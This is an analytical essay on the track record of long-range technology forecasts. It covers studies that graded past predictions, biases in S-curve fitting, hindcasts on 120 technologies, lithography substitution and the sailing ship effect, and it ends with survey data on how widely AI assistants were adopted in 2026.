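*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists and futurists rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

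About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any other field. Two later studies found a similar pattern. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain the difference from their data. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 1990s predictions about warfare in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, but accuracy was much higher for technologies that collect and process information than for those meant to have physical effects.

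Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to be their expected success rate, which would make them hugely overconfident. The book's next list counts against a milder reading he considers, that they meant only that most items had a good chance. It gives 25 "less likely" possibilities even odds, give or take a factor of five. Five-to-one odds, the top of that range, are a probability of 83%, so the main hundred items should have been likelier still. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to know how difficult the forecasts were.

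### 423 forecasts and a 30% rule

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded a broader collection for a philanthropic funder. Her team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. The team could check 435, and dropped 12 with extreme errors. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. An event forecast in 1970 for 1990 had to happen between 1984 and 1996.

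By this rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column is calculated from her counts of events that had happened by the time she checked.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Happened at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% |
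| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but her figures do not support this for expert opinion. Experts scored 17%, compared with 21% for random guesses. With 58 forecasts, that gap could be due to chance, but her test checked only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method did better. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since nobody forecasts by picking years at random. A forecast of no change would have been a harder baseline to beat, and it did better than Marchetti's energy curves.

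The table is weaker evidence about methods than it seems, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study at the RAND Corporation, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. A poor score for expert opinion may only mean that the 1964 panel was poor or that it answered harder questions.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts in their earlier collection and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. They inferred that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's collection, however, only a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with two-thirds of the trend forecasts.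 Quantitative methods were better at predicting timing in both collections, but any advantage experts have in predicting whether something will happen probably depends on which experts and questions a study includes.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether shorter forecasts are more accurate. Fye and colleagues found that they were, while Mullins found success rates of 34 to 37% whether forecasters looked ten years ahead or more than twenty. But Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, and her rule allows an error of nine years either way for a thirty-year forecast and only three for a ten-year forecast.

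Both studies report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's result covers only the 236 forecasts whose events she could date. Most of the others had not come true, and many of those were surely too optimistic. The scoring rule used here would count them as "not reached", and including them would raise the share of forecasts that were too early.

### How much depends on the grader

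Albright and Mullins both graded forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Mullins used a different selection of 32 and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%, compared with Albright's 45%. The two rates are fairly close given how differently they worked. But Albright's eight panellists differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and disagreed most about vaguely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

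Averaging the ratings also affected the result. If five panellists gave a forecast a 2, meaning that it had materialised, and three gave it a 3, meaning "not yet", the average was 2.4 and the forecast failed, although it would have passed by majority vote.

Mullins's team used at least moderate interpretation for about 41% of the forecasts they checked. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so the team assumed the panel meant something else. The team gave up on 43% of the usable forecasts because they lacked time or evidence. If those were the vaguest ones, the 36% applies to forecasts that were clearer than average.

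Scores for famous futurists can vary widely between graders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder that commissioned Mullins, concluded in a 2022 essay on the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein that futurists' track record seemed "fine". That year the programmer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists and found that most were right about 10% of the time or less. He considered Karnofsky's graders too lenient. Luu gave Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about computing, about 7%, while Kurzweil had given himself 86% for his predictions about 2009. The two may not have graded the same predictions, but that could not plausibly explain the whole twelvefold gap.

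The claim that "about half" of technology forecasts come true depends partly on how the forecasts were graded. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the same people applied the same rule to each group. In such comparisons, computing forecasts have scored higher than others under three different grading rules.

### Why ceilings fitted early are too low

A growth curve leaves less room for interpretation because it predicts a number for every year. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial series that followed a logistic curve with random scatter of about 10%, then fitted curves to the early part of each. He had set the true ceiling, so he could measure the error directly.

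When a series had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 of the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55. The error disappeared only once 30 to 40% of the curve was visible. The fitted halfway date was also about three years too early, because a curve reaches half of a lower ceiling sooner. A typical forecast followed the true curve up to about 20% of the true ceiling and then flattened out. Wagenvoort suggests this helps explain Amara's law, that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

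At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only about 5% below the exponential it initially followed. That gap is half the size of the random scatter, so many pairs of ceiling and halfway date fit almost equally well. The growth rate is much less uncertain, because fifty years of data determine a slope well even if each year is noisy.

This explains why the estimated ceilings vary so much, but it explains less well why most of them are too low, a result that Wagenvoort shows by simulation but does not prove. The result also depends on the fitting method. When he fitted the curve directly to the quantities, without the Fisher–Pry transformation, the median ceiling was 0.7 of the true one, but a quarter of the fits put it at 20 times the true level or higher.

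To correct the fitted ceilings, Wagenvoort generates new artificial series with the growth rate and scatter estimated from the real data, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the real estimate by the same factor. This correction brought the median ceiling close to the true one in the simulations. Applied to data up to 2024, it puts solar capacity at about 9,000 GW and the electric share of new car sales at about 70% in 2030. The solar figure would now require adding about 1,250 GW a year, twice the 2025 rate. The car figure would require the ratio of electric to other cars to keep growing almost as fast as it has since 2020.

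These two forecasts are doubtful, judging by Wagenvoort's own simulations. His method worked less well when he doubled the simulated scatter, and he estimates that the scatter in the real series is about four to five times the original simulated level. He presents the forecasts as illustrations.

The growth rate is also less certain in real data than in simulations. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of climate policy for cars, warns that forecasters need data from beyond the halfway point to determine how fast a technology spreads. The simulations show that earlier data can be enough when a series really is logistic. But when Wagenvoort fitted curves to real technologies at 5% of their ceilings, the growth rates were about 25% lower than those from the complete histories. An error of that size would make a ten-year takeover appear to take more than thirteen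 years.

### Gompertz and Bertalanffy–Richards

Real technologies may also not follow a logistic curve at all. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, names the logistic and the Gompertz as the two most widely used S-curves. Benjamin Gompertz devised his curve in 1825 to describe human mortality. If f is the fraction of the ceiling that a technology has reached, then

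df/dt = k f ln(1/f)

The Gompertz curve's percentage growth rate, k ln(1/f), falls by a constant proportion every year from the start, so the curve has no period of steady exponential growth. It rises fastest at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic, and then levels off slowly.

The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe growth in living things, has an extra number, β, that controls its asymmetry:

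df/dt = k f (1 − f^β)

This is the logistic when β = 1, and it approaches the Gompertz as β approaches zero, with k rescaled to compensate. Wagenvoort, Farmer, Lafond and Joel Dyer found that a single value of β, about 2/3, suits most technologies. With this value, the curve begins almost exponentially, like the logistic, but rises fastest at 46% of the ceiling. The table shows how quickly growth slows on each curve, with the percentage growth rate at 5% of the ceiling set to 100.

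| Fraction of ceiling reached | Logistic | Bertalanffy–Richards | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 95 | 91 | 77 |
| 25% | 79 | 70 | 46 |
| 50% | 53 | 43 | 23 |
| 80% | 21 | 16 | 7 |

If a technology is growing 30% a year at 5% of its ceiling, its growth at the halfway point would be 16% a year on a logistic curve and 7% on a Gompertz curve. The choice of curve therefore greatly affects predicted dates, even if the ceiling is known.

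### Hindcasts on 120 technologies

Wagenvoort's team gathered 1,362 series, from medieval monasteries and American canals to mobile phones, and narrowed them to 120 technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. When they rescaled each series by its own ceiling, speed and date, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve explained 93% of the variation. Fisher and Pry's overlay worked in much the same way, and the 93% likewise measures how well the curve fits after the fact.

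The hindcasts are a better test. Each one fits a curve only to the data up to a given fraction of a technology's ceiling. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for a forecast at 5% of the ceiling. The next table gives the median errors of those forecasts as factors. A factor of 2 means that half the forecasts were more than twice the actual level or less than half of it.

| Level when checked | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
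|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Wagenvoort describes forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling as typically within a factor of two, but his median errors are mostly somewhat larger. The forecasts are still far better than assuming no growth, which would be wrong by a factor of 10 at the halfway point and 20 at the ceiling. But errors of this size are large for a decision about market share. If a curve puts the ceiling at 30% of a market and the median error is a factor of 2.4, there is an even chance that the true ceiling is below 12.5% or above 72%.

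The forecasts from the Bertalanffy–Richards curve were not systematically too low, although ceilings fitted at 5% usually were in the simulations, largely because Wagenvoort assumed high ceilings on the evidence of other technologies. He used Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data come in. Before fitting, he gave the highest probability to a ceiling 36 times the latest level of use. This assumption strongly affects the forecasts because data at 5% provide little information about the ceiling. Errors rose when he widened the starting range and fell when he adjusted it to roughly how far the technology had come. He and his colleagues chose the starting ranges and the value of β with the complete histories available, so even these hindcasts contain some hindsight.

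The team prefers the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which seems right for forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, where Gompertz forecasts were typically almost 50% too low. But for forecasts made at 10, 25 or 50%, the Gompertz curve had the smallest typical error of the three. Wagenvoort attributes this to its downward bias cancelling other errors. That is plausible at 10%, but not at 25%, where the two curves had biases of about the same size, or at 50%, where the Gompertz curve had the smaller one. A forecaster whose technology is already well established has little reason to avoid the Gompertz curve, except that its error ranges at 25% were less reliable.

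All the curves produced ranges that were too narrow. The team then widened them by a factor fitted to the same 120 technologies, and showed that leaving out any one technology hardly changed the result. In a separate test, Wagenvoort supplied the true ceiling, fitted the curve to data up to 10% of it, and forecast the year in which each technology would reach half the ceiling. His 68% ranges contained the actual year for only 33% of the technologies, and for 55% after widening.

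The same test shows how far off forecast dates are when the ceiling is known. With data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, the median forecast of the halfway date was about eight years too late, and with data up to 10% it was less than two years too late. For American landlines and e-books, by contrast, forecasters expected the newcomer to reach half the market earlier than it did. They had assumed that the newcomer would take the whole market, while the test measures the 120 technologies against the levels at which they actually stopped.

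### The Bass model's poor result

Wagenvoort also tried the Bass model, and its forecasts were much too low and its error ranges very unreliable. Earlier comparisons disagree about which model forecasts best, as he notes in his review, and the Bass model came first in some of them, mostly in marketing. One bad result would not outweigh those, even if the test had not put the model at a disadvantage.

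Wagenvoort fixed the ratio of imitation to independent adoption, q/p, at 14, so that the Bass curve would rise fastest at the same point as the Bertalanffy–Richards curve. At that ratio, people adopting on their own initiative account for more than half of new adoption until the technology reaches 1/14 of its ceiling, or about 7%. Before that point, the percentage growth rate falls steeply, so this curve cannot fit a technology that grows exponentially from 0.1% to 5% of its ceiling, as solar power may be doing. Forecasters normally estimate p and q from the data, which lets q/p be as large as needed. Wagenvoort also kept the starting ranges he had chosen for the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, and for that reason he draws no strong conclusion.

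The ratio itself is unsurprising. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) averaged the results of many marketing studies and found p of about 0.03 and q of about 0.38, a ratio of nearly 13. Those studies mostly covered consumer products with a launch date and an advertising budget, so independent buyers mattered from the start. Canals, tractors and nitrogen fertiliser had nothing comparable. The Bass model is probably still a reasonable choice for the kind of product it was designed for. Wagenvoort's test mainly shows that average values from marketing do not carry over to technology in general.

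### Solar power to 2050

Wagenvoort mainly applies his method to solar power, which he kept out of the 120 technologies. His median forecast for 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year of useful energy, meaning energy after losses in delivery and use. That is roughly as much as the world consumes today from all sources, and about ten times the typical figure in 1,837 scenarios collected for the United Nations climate panel. His 90% range is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours.

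The range is so wide because solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from exponential, so the data barely constrain its ceiling. Solar power could be at anywhere from 0.3 to 14% of its eventual level. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, so its forecast is much narrower, at 4 to 17 petawatt-hours with a median of 5.

The solar forecast has a median capacity of about 75,000 GW in 2050 and a range of 13,000 to 430,000 GW. To reach the median, the world would have to add nearly 3,000 GW a year on average, almost five times as much as in 2025. If it kept adding only 600 GW a year, as the IEA projects for the next few years, it would have about 18,000 GW in 2050, still within the range. The forecast therefore cannot settle the dispute between the agency and its critics, though it puts the agency's path near the bottom of the range suggested by past technologies.

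A hindcast of solar power from 2010 supports a high forecast, because actual growth stayed within its 95% range, near the upper edge. However, the curve does not account for energy demand or the value of midday electricity, and the top of the 2050 range is nearly six times the world's present use of useful energy.

Two other hindcasts show the method's weaknesses. From data up to 1974, the median forecast of nuclear output in 2024 was more than four times the actual figure. The actual figure was within the 95% range, but that range was too wide to help anyone decide how many reactors to build. Gas and hydropower output rose above the forecast range because total energy demand kept growing while the curve's ceiling stayed fixed. A forecast of their shares did better, for the reason Peterka gave in 1977.

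### The technologies that are missing

The sample included only technologies that had at least ten recorded data points, five of them from before the technology reached 35% of its ceiling, and that had visibly levelled off. A product that sold for three years and vanished usually leaves no such record, so the sample can show how technologies tend to grow when they do grow, but not how often new ones fail.

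"Success" here means reaching a ceiling, which is the level at which growth stopped and can be well short of the whole market. E-books, which stopped at about a fifth of American trade sales, could in principle qualify. But a forecaster who sees a newcomer with 2% of a market doesn't know whether that is 5% of a 40% ceiling or nearly all of a 2.2% ceiling. The hindcasts assume the first case, because the researchers worked out each technology's position on its curve afterwards. Nobody has measured how many newcomers stall early, but if a third do, a newcomer with a 60% chance of passing some level according to the curve has a real chance of 40%.

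The team also excluded the years in which a technology declined. Its procedure identified a decline in 306 of the 1,362 series, though the team later judged some of these declines to be noise. If margarine had been among the 306, its record would have ended near its peak in the 1970s, and Fisher and Pry's curve would have looked only moderately wrong. The hindcasts therefore don't test how well the curves predict reversals.

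The team also removed technologies that showed no sign of levelling off, such as high-speed rail and satellite launches, which leaves out some whose ceilings may turn out to be very high. Wagenvoort got similar results with a looser selection of 154 technologies that included these and other doubtful series. This suggests that the team's choices within their database had little effect on the results, but the test could not include technologies that nobody recorded.

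The selection may also distort the study's finding that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. A technology introduced in 1990 could be in the sample only if it had nearly reached its ceiling by the 2020s, while one introduced in 1850 had more than a century and a half to do so. Slow technologies from recent decades are missing because they have not finished growing, so the recent ones in the sample would look fast even if technologies in general were spreading no faster than before.

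## What separated the accurate forecasts from the others

Large samples show how big the errors usually are, but not why one forecast was too fast and another too slow. The six cases help explain this. The table applies the scoring rule to twelve forecasts from these cases. "Too early" means the forecaster expected a level sooner than it was reached.

| Forecast | Made in | Share at the time | Direction | Ceiling or forecast level | Timing |
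|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine replaces butter (Fisher and Pry) | 1971 | 67% | Right until 1976 | Almost 30 points too high | Not reached |
| Synthetic fibres replace natural ones in the US (Fisher and Pry) | 1971 | Over half | Right until about 1982 | About 30 points too high | Not reached |
| Gas supplies half of world energy by 2000 (Marchetti) | 1970s | Under a fifth | Right | 27 points too high | Not reached |
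| 1,200 GW of US nuclear power by 2000 (Atomic Energy Commission) | 1974 | About 6% of electricity | Right | Over 10 times too high | Not reached |
| 294 GW of solar power in 2030 (IEA) | 2010 | Under 1% of electricity | Right | None given | At least 12 years too late |
| 46 million electric cars in 2040 (OPEC) | 2015 | About 0.1% of cars | Right | None given | 16 years too late |
| 900,000 mobile phones in 2000 (author uncertain) | About 1980 | None | None given | About 120 times too low | 13 years too late |
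| Computer-controlled telephone switches reach 99% in 1993–95 (Technology Futures) | 1987 | Over 80% | Right | Right | Right |
| Established companies' landlines fall to 71 million by 2010 (Technology Futures) | 2006 | A tenth of homes had only mobiles | Right | None given | About 4 years too early |
| E-books take half of US consumer book spending in 2016 (PwC) | 2012 | 15% in 2011 | Right until 2014 | About 30 points too high | Not reached |
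| AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021 (Hinton) | 2016 | Almost none | Partly right | None given | At least 5 years too early |
| Search engine volume falls 25% by 2026 (Gartner) | 2024 | Chatbots had a few percent | Wrong | None given | Not reached |

Eleven of these forecasts predicted a direction of change. Six were right throughout, three were right until the newcomer's share began to fall, one is partly right, and Gartner's was wrong from the start. Seven predicted a ceiling or a level, and six of those missed by at least 27 points or a factor of ten.

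Timing falls between the two, though the comparison isn't clean, because a forecast that set the ceiling too high also gets counted as "not reached". The speed of growth was fairly predictable while growth lasted. Fisher and Pry's curve for synthetic fibres was about three percentage points out after eleven years. Forecast dates were much less accurate for technologies that had barely started to spread, such as solar power in 2010.

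A long record did not guarantee accuracy. The one forecast that was right on every count was made when the substitution was four-fifths complete, but Fisher and Pry's forecast for margarine was not fully accurate even though margarine already had two-thirds of its market. A small starting share does not explain which way a forecast missed. Forecasters overestimated how quickly nuclear power and e-books would spread and underestimated solar power, electric cars and mobile phones, though all five had small shares at the time.

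### Ten generations of chipmaking machines

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) offers an explanation for some of these differences. It distinguishes how well a product performs as built from how well it performs in use. An electric car's performance in use, for example, depends on charging stations as well as its battery. A better technology may therefore not replace the old one until its complements, the things people use with it, are ready. Meanwhile, the old technology may keep improving.

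They tested this on lithography, the step in chipmaking in which a machine transfers a circuit pattern to a silicon wafer. The chipmaker supplies two complements: a mask (the template for the pattern) and a resist (the sensitive coating that records it). Ten new generations of machine reached the market between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer detail than its predecessor when it first went on sale, and chipmakers always wanted finer detail, so one might expect all ten to have replaced their predecessors quickly.

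Adner and Kapoor counted articles in a trade journal about mask and resist problems for each generation, and rated the difficulty as high if the count was above the average of 4.6. They measured the old generation's room to improve by comparing its best machine on sale when the new generation appeared with the best one sold afterwards. They also interviewed 32 industry experts. The table gives the number of years from a new generation's first sale until it outsold the previously dominant generation.

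| Newcomer's complements | Old technology had little room to improve | Old technology had much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready | 2, 2, 4 and 5 years | 7 years |
| Far from ready | Never, in two cases | 11 years, 11 years and never |

Both factors affected the machines that used light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, which were first sold in 1988. Existing resists could not absorb enough energy at that wavelength, and chemists needed several years to develop a new kind. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, a new mask technique had reduced the smallest detail the previous generation could produce from 500 to 350 nanometres, so the new machines faced stronger competition than they had at launch.

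Ten cases are few to divide among four categories, and one category has only a single case. Adner and Kapoor predicted a long delay and then a rapid takeover for X-rays and electron beams, two new technologies with unready complements and a stagnant rival. The takeover never came because another new technology, with easier complements, took over first.

A more serious problem is that Adner and Kapoor measured the old technology's room to improve by how much it did improve. An old technology that survives longer has more time to improve, so a slow substitution causes some of the improvement used to explain it. In their own history, for example, the industry's planners estimated in 1991 that the 248-nanometre machines could print details no smaller than 250 nanometres. When the next generation ran late, chipmakers and their suppliers moved research money back to the old machines, which reached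 130 nanometres in 2001. Much of the old technology's improvement thus resulted from the delay. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that they measured only the improvement that took place, but reply that the experts agreed about which bottlenecks limited each generation.

### A physical limit that moved

Experts in this industry had agreed about limits before and been wrong. From 1977 they repeatedly predicted that lithography using light was close to its limit, and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it before 1990. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and worked out where the predictions had come from. They rested on a standard formula in optics:

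smallest detail = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the resist. The experts took k₁ as 1, NA as 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength as about 0.24 micrometres, which gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

The NA limit of 0.167 depended partly on what chipmakers were used to. A larger lens prints finer detail but keeps the image sharp over a shorter distance, called the depth of focus. This distance is 0.5 × λ / NA². With k₁ at 1, dividing it by the smallest printable detail gives 0.5 / NA. Chipmakers wanted this ratio to be at least 3, so NA could not exceed 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. The curved mirrors in 1970s machines also could not go much beyond that.

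Then a new machine design replaced the mirrors with glass lenses, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon learned to make large ones. Chipmakers learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which allowed an NA of 0.5 and lowered the limit to 0.48 micrometres. Better resists and tighter process control cut k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories, and the laboratory value lowers the limit to 0.24 micrometres. The formula was correct, but the experts had wrongly assumed that current practice would not change.

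Forecasters made the same mistake after Henderson's study. In 1994 industry experts put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. In December 2002 Hogan, a technology journalist, reported that the most advanced machines were expected to use extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.4 nanometres, by the end of the decade. In April 2014 EEJournal (2014) described the technology as "still not here", and chipmakers began mass production with it only around 2019.

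EEJournal more accurately predicted how far new chipmaking machines would replace older ones. It expected chipmakers to use the expensive new machines only for the few layers of a chip that needed them and the older ones for the rest, as they still do. Considering what each layer required gave a more accurate forecast than extrapolating the new machines' progress would have.

### The sailing ship effect

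Some writers argue that old technologies improve because new ones threaten them. They call this the sailing ship effect, after the belief that builders of sailing ships innovated rapidly in response to steam. If the effect were common, forecasters should expect a threatened technology to improve faster than before.

The historical evidence is mostly against the "sailing ship effect", the idea that competition from a new technology spurs improvements in the old one. *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) re-examined two supposed examples, found the effect in neither, and concluded that it is probably rare. Even the original example is doubtful. *The "sailing ship effect"* (Mendonça, 2013) found that merchant sailing ships were modernised before steamships became effective competitors. *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2017)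 used daily log entries to show that sailing ships were already improving in the decades before steam could compete on ocean routes.

The dispute over the sailing-ship effect is still open. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, ran new statistical tests and found the effect in the competition between sail and steam. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, compared the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. A standard linear test found no influence in either direction, but a more flexible non-linear test found that one type tended to follow the other. With about fifty yearly figures, a link found only in the second test is weak evidence. Average size is also an ambiguous measure, since it would rise without any innovation if steam drove out the smaller sailing ships first.

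In lithography, the old machines improved for three reasons. Canon kept developing one generation of machines after Nikon had started selling the next, which is the sailing ship effect in the strict sense. Lens materials developed for new machines also improved the old ones. And when new machines were late, chipmakers paid for improvements to the old ones, a response to the delay rather than to competition from the new machines. Forecasters have better grounds for assuming that an old technology will keep improving at its existing rate than that it will suddenly speed up or stop.

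### The two factors in the six cases

It is easy to make an explanation fit when the outcomes are known, so the failures here are more informative than the successes.

The two factors fit mobile phones well. Early mobile phones lacked masts and good batteries, and landlines could never become portable. Adner and Kapoor's scheme predicts a long wait followed by rapid growth in such a case. The forecast of 900,000 phones took account of the missing masts and batteries, but not of whether anyone would build them.

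AI in radiology and search also fits this pattern, if complements include rules as well as equipment. Payment and liability rules still favour human radiologists, who are the old technology here and improve by using AI. Google likewise added AI answers to its search engine. Lagging complements and an improving old technology both point to slow substitution, and in search they also make it hard to say which technology people are using.

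In a 2011 draft of their paper, Adner and Kapoor put fully electric cars in the group where they expected the slowest substitution. Petrol cars still outsell them worldwide, so this has held up. But the scheme only ranks technologies by how quickly they should take over, without giving dates. It also leaves out taxes and tariffs, which account for much of the difference in electric car adoption between Norway and the United States. Adner and Kapoor limited their study to technical factors and claim only that their scheme predicts the pace better than ignoring complements and rivals would.

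The two factors are less helpful for energy. Gas needs pipelines, which take decades to build, and this should have made Marchetti's forecast look too fast. But nuclear power suffered mainly from rising reactor costs, and solar power benefited from falling panel costs. Neither factor covers these cost changes, because every new lithography machine already outperformed its rival when it went on sale, whereas solar panels in 2010 were a far more expensive source of electricity than coal.

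The third factor is therefore the new technology's own cost, which separates the forecasts that were too slow from several that were too fast. Solar panels, batteries and phones became much cheaper or better as output grew, while reactors and e-books did not. The pattern comes from only a handful of cases, but it agrees with the tests of Wright's law on dozens of products.

E-books are the clearest failure of the two-factor explanation. Reading devices and digital editions were available by 2010, and printed books had little room to improve, so the explanation implies that e-books would take over quickly. They did grow quickly at first, but growth stopped while print still held four-fifths of the market. Adner and Kapoor accept that an old technology can survive in niches, but print's share is too large to count as one.

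The lithography study could not have found this because of the industry it covered. The researchers chose lithography partly because its customers had wanted the same thing for decades, and in their data the fineness of detail alone accounted for 88% of the variation in machine prices. That made it easier to isolate the two factors, but it also removed the differences between buyers that kept picture books in print and hybrid corn off the dry fields of western Kansas. A study of such similar customers can explain how fast a new technology replaces an old one, but it reveals little about how far the replacement will go.

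The two factors also would not have led a forecaster to expect the reversals in margarine and cotton. Margarine needed no complements, and butter hardly changed, yet the substitution took decades and then reversed when health advice turned against margarine. Changes in taste and trade brought cotton back.

### Questions to put to a new forecast

Most of the errors in the table came from assumptions that someone could have questioned when the forecasts appeared, and doing so would have exposed many of the errors.

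- What exactly will the newcomer replace? Hinton had evidence about a task and gave advice about a job.
- Does the decision depend on share or on quantity? Coal lost share while people burned more of it.
- Where does the ceiling come from? Fisher and Pry's 100% for margarine came with their model. Adding up separate ceilings for each kind of book would have cast doubt on PwC's forecast for e-books.
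- What else must be in place, and is anyone paying for it? Mobile phones needed masts, which subscribers paid for.
- Can the old technology improve, or take over the newcomer's best features? Light-based lithography outlived decades of predictions, and Google added AI answers to its own search engine.
- Has the forecaster frozen a cost that is falling, or ignored one that is rising? The IEA underestimated the fall in solar costs, and nuclear planners the rise in reactor costs.
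- Did the growth so far depend on a temporary push? Equal-access rules gave digital telephone switches one in America, and a purchase grant did the same for electric cars in Germany.
- How much would a small change in one assumption alter the result? IIASA's model built breeder reactors because of a cost advantage of 2%.
- Who benefits if people believe the forecast? Telephone companies paid for the forecasts that their own equipment would soon be obsolete.
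- What would show that the forecast was wrong, and by when? Hinton's current forecast about reading scans has no date.

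## Forecasting the adoption of AI assistants

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that people talk to or give tasks to. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A forecast that assistants will "take over" by some year could refer to the number of people who have tried one, the number who use one every week, the share of work hours in which people use one, the share of tasks they hand over entirely, or the jobs and products that assistants displace. These quantities differ widely. In spring 2026, about 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, but they used it in only about 6% of work hours.

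### Where adoption stood in 2026

Few surveys have repeated the same question for long enough to show a trend. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) reports one that has asked Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since summer 2024 whether they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey to show how much they use it on the job. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results for all industries. The bureau has also asked businesses twice whether AI changed how many people they employ, and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) compares the answers. Worldwide user counts come from the AI companies themselves, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives OpenAI's.

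| Quantity (American unless stated) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 44.6%, summer 2024 | 61.8%, spring 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2%, summer 2024 | 39.2%, spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
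| Work hours in which people used generative AI | 4.1%, late 2024 | 6.3%, spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Businesses where AI reduced employment in the past six months | 2.6%, winter 2023–24 | 2.0%, winter 2025–26 | Tabarrok |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT, worldwide | 900 million, February 2026 | Over 1.2 billion, December 2026 | DoNews |

Workers also estimate how much longer their work would have taken without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the time saved at 2.2% of all work hours. Since people used AI in 6.3% of hours, each assisted hour saved about 20 minutes, if the workers' estimates are right.

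No survey directly measures how many tasks people hand over to AI. The closest is an index of the share of workers doing a given task who use AI for it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that this share is at least a fifth for more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half for fewer than 3%. Using AI on a task can mean anything from checking a sentence to delegating the whole job. Conversation logs give some idea of delegation. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that users of its assistant Claude gave it a complete task, with little back and forth, in 39% of conversations, up from 27% eight months earlier. But that is a share of chats with one product, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues warn that analyses of chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities common to many occupations.

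There is little sign yet that assistants displace jobs. In the latest Census supplement, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their employment, 2.3% said it had increased it, and slightly fewer said it had reduced it. These are counts of businesses, so a corporation that cut a thousand jobs counts the same as a shop that cut one.

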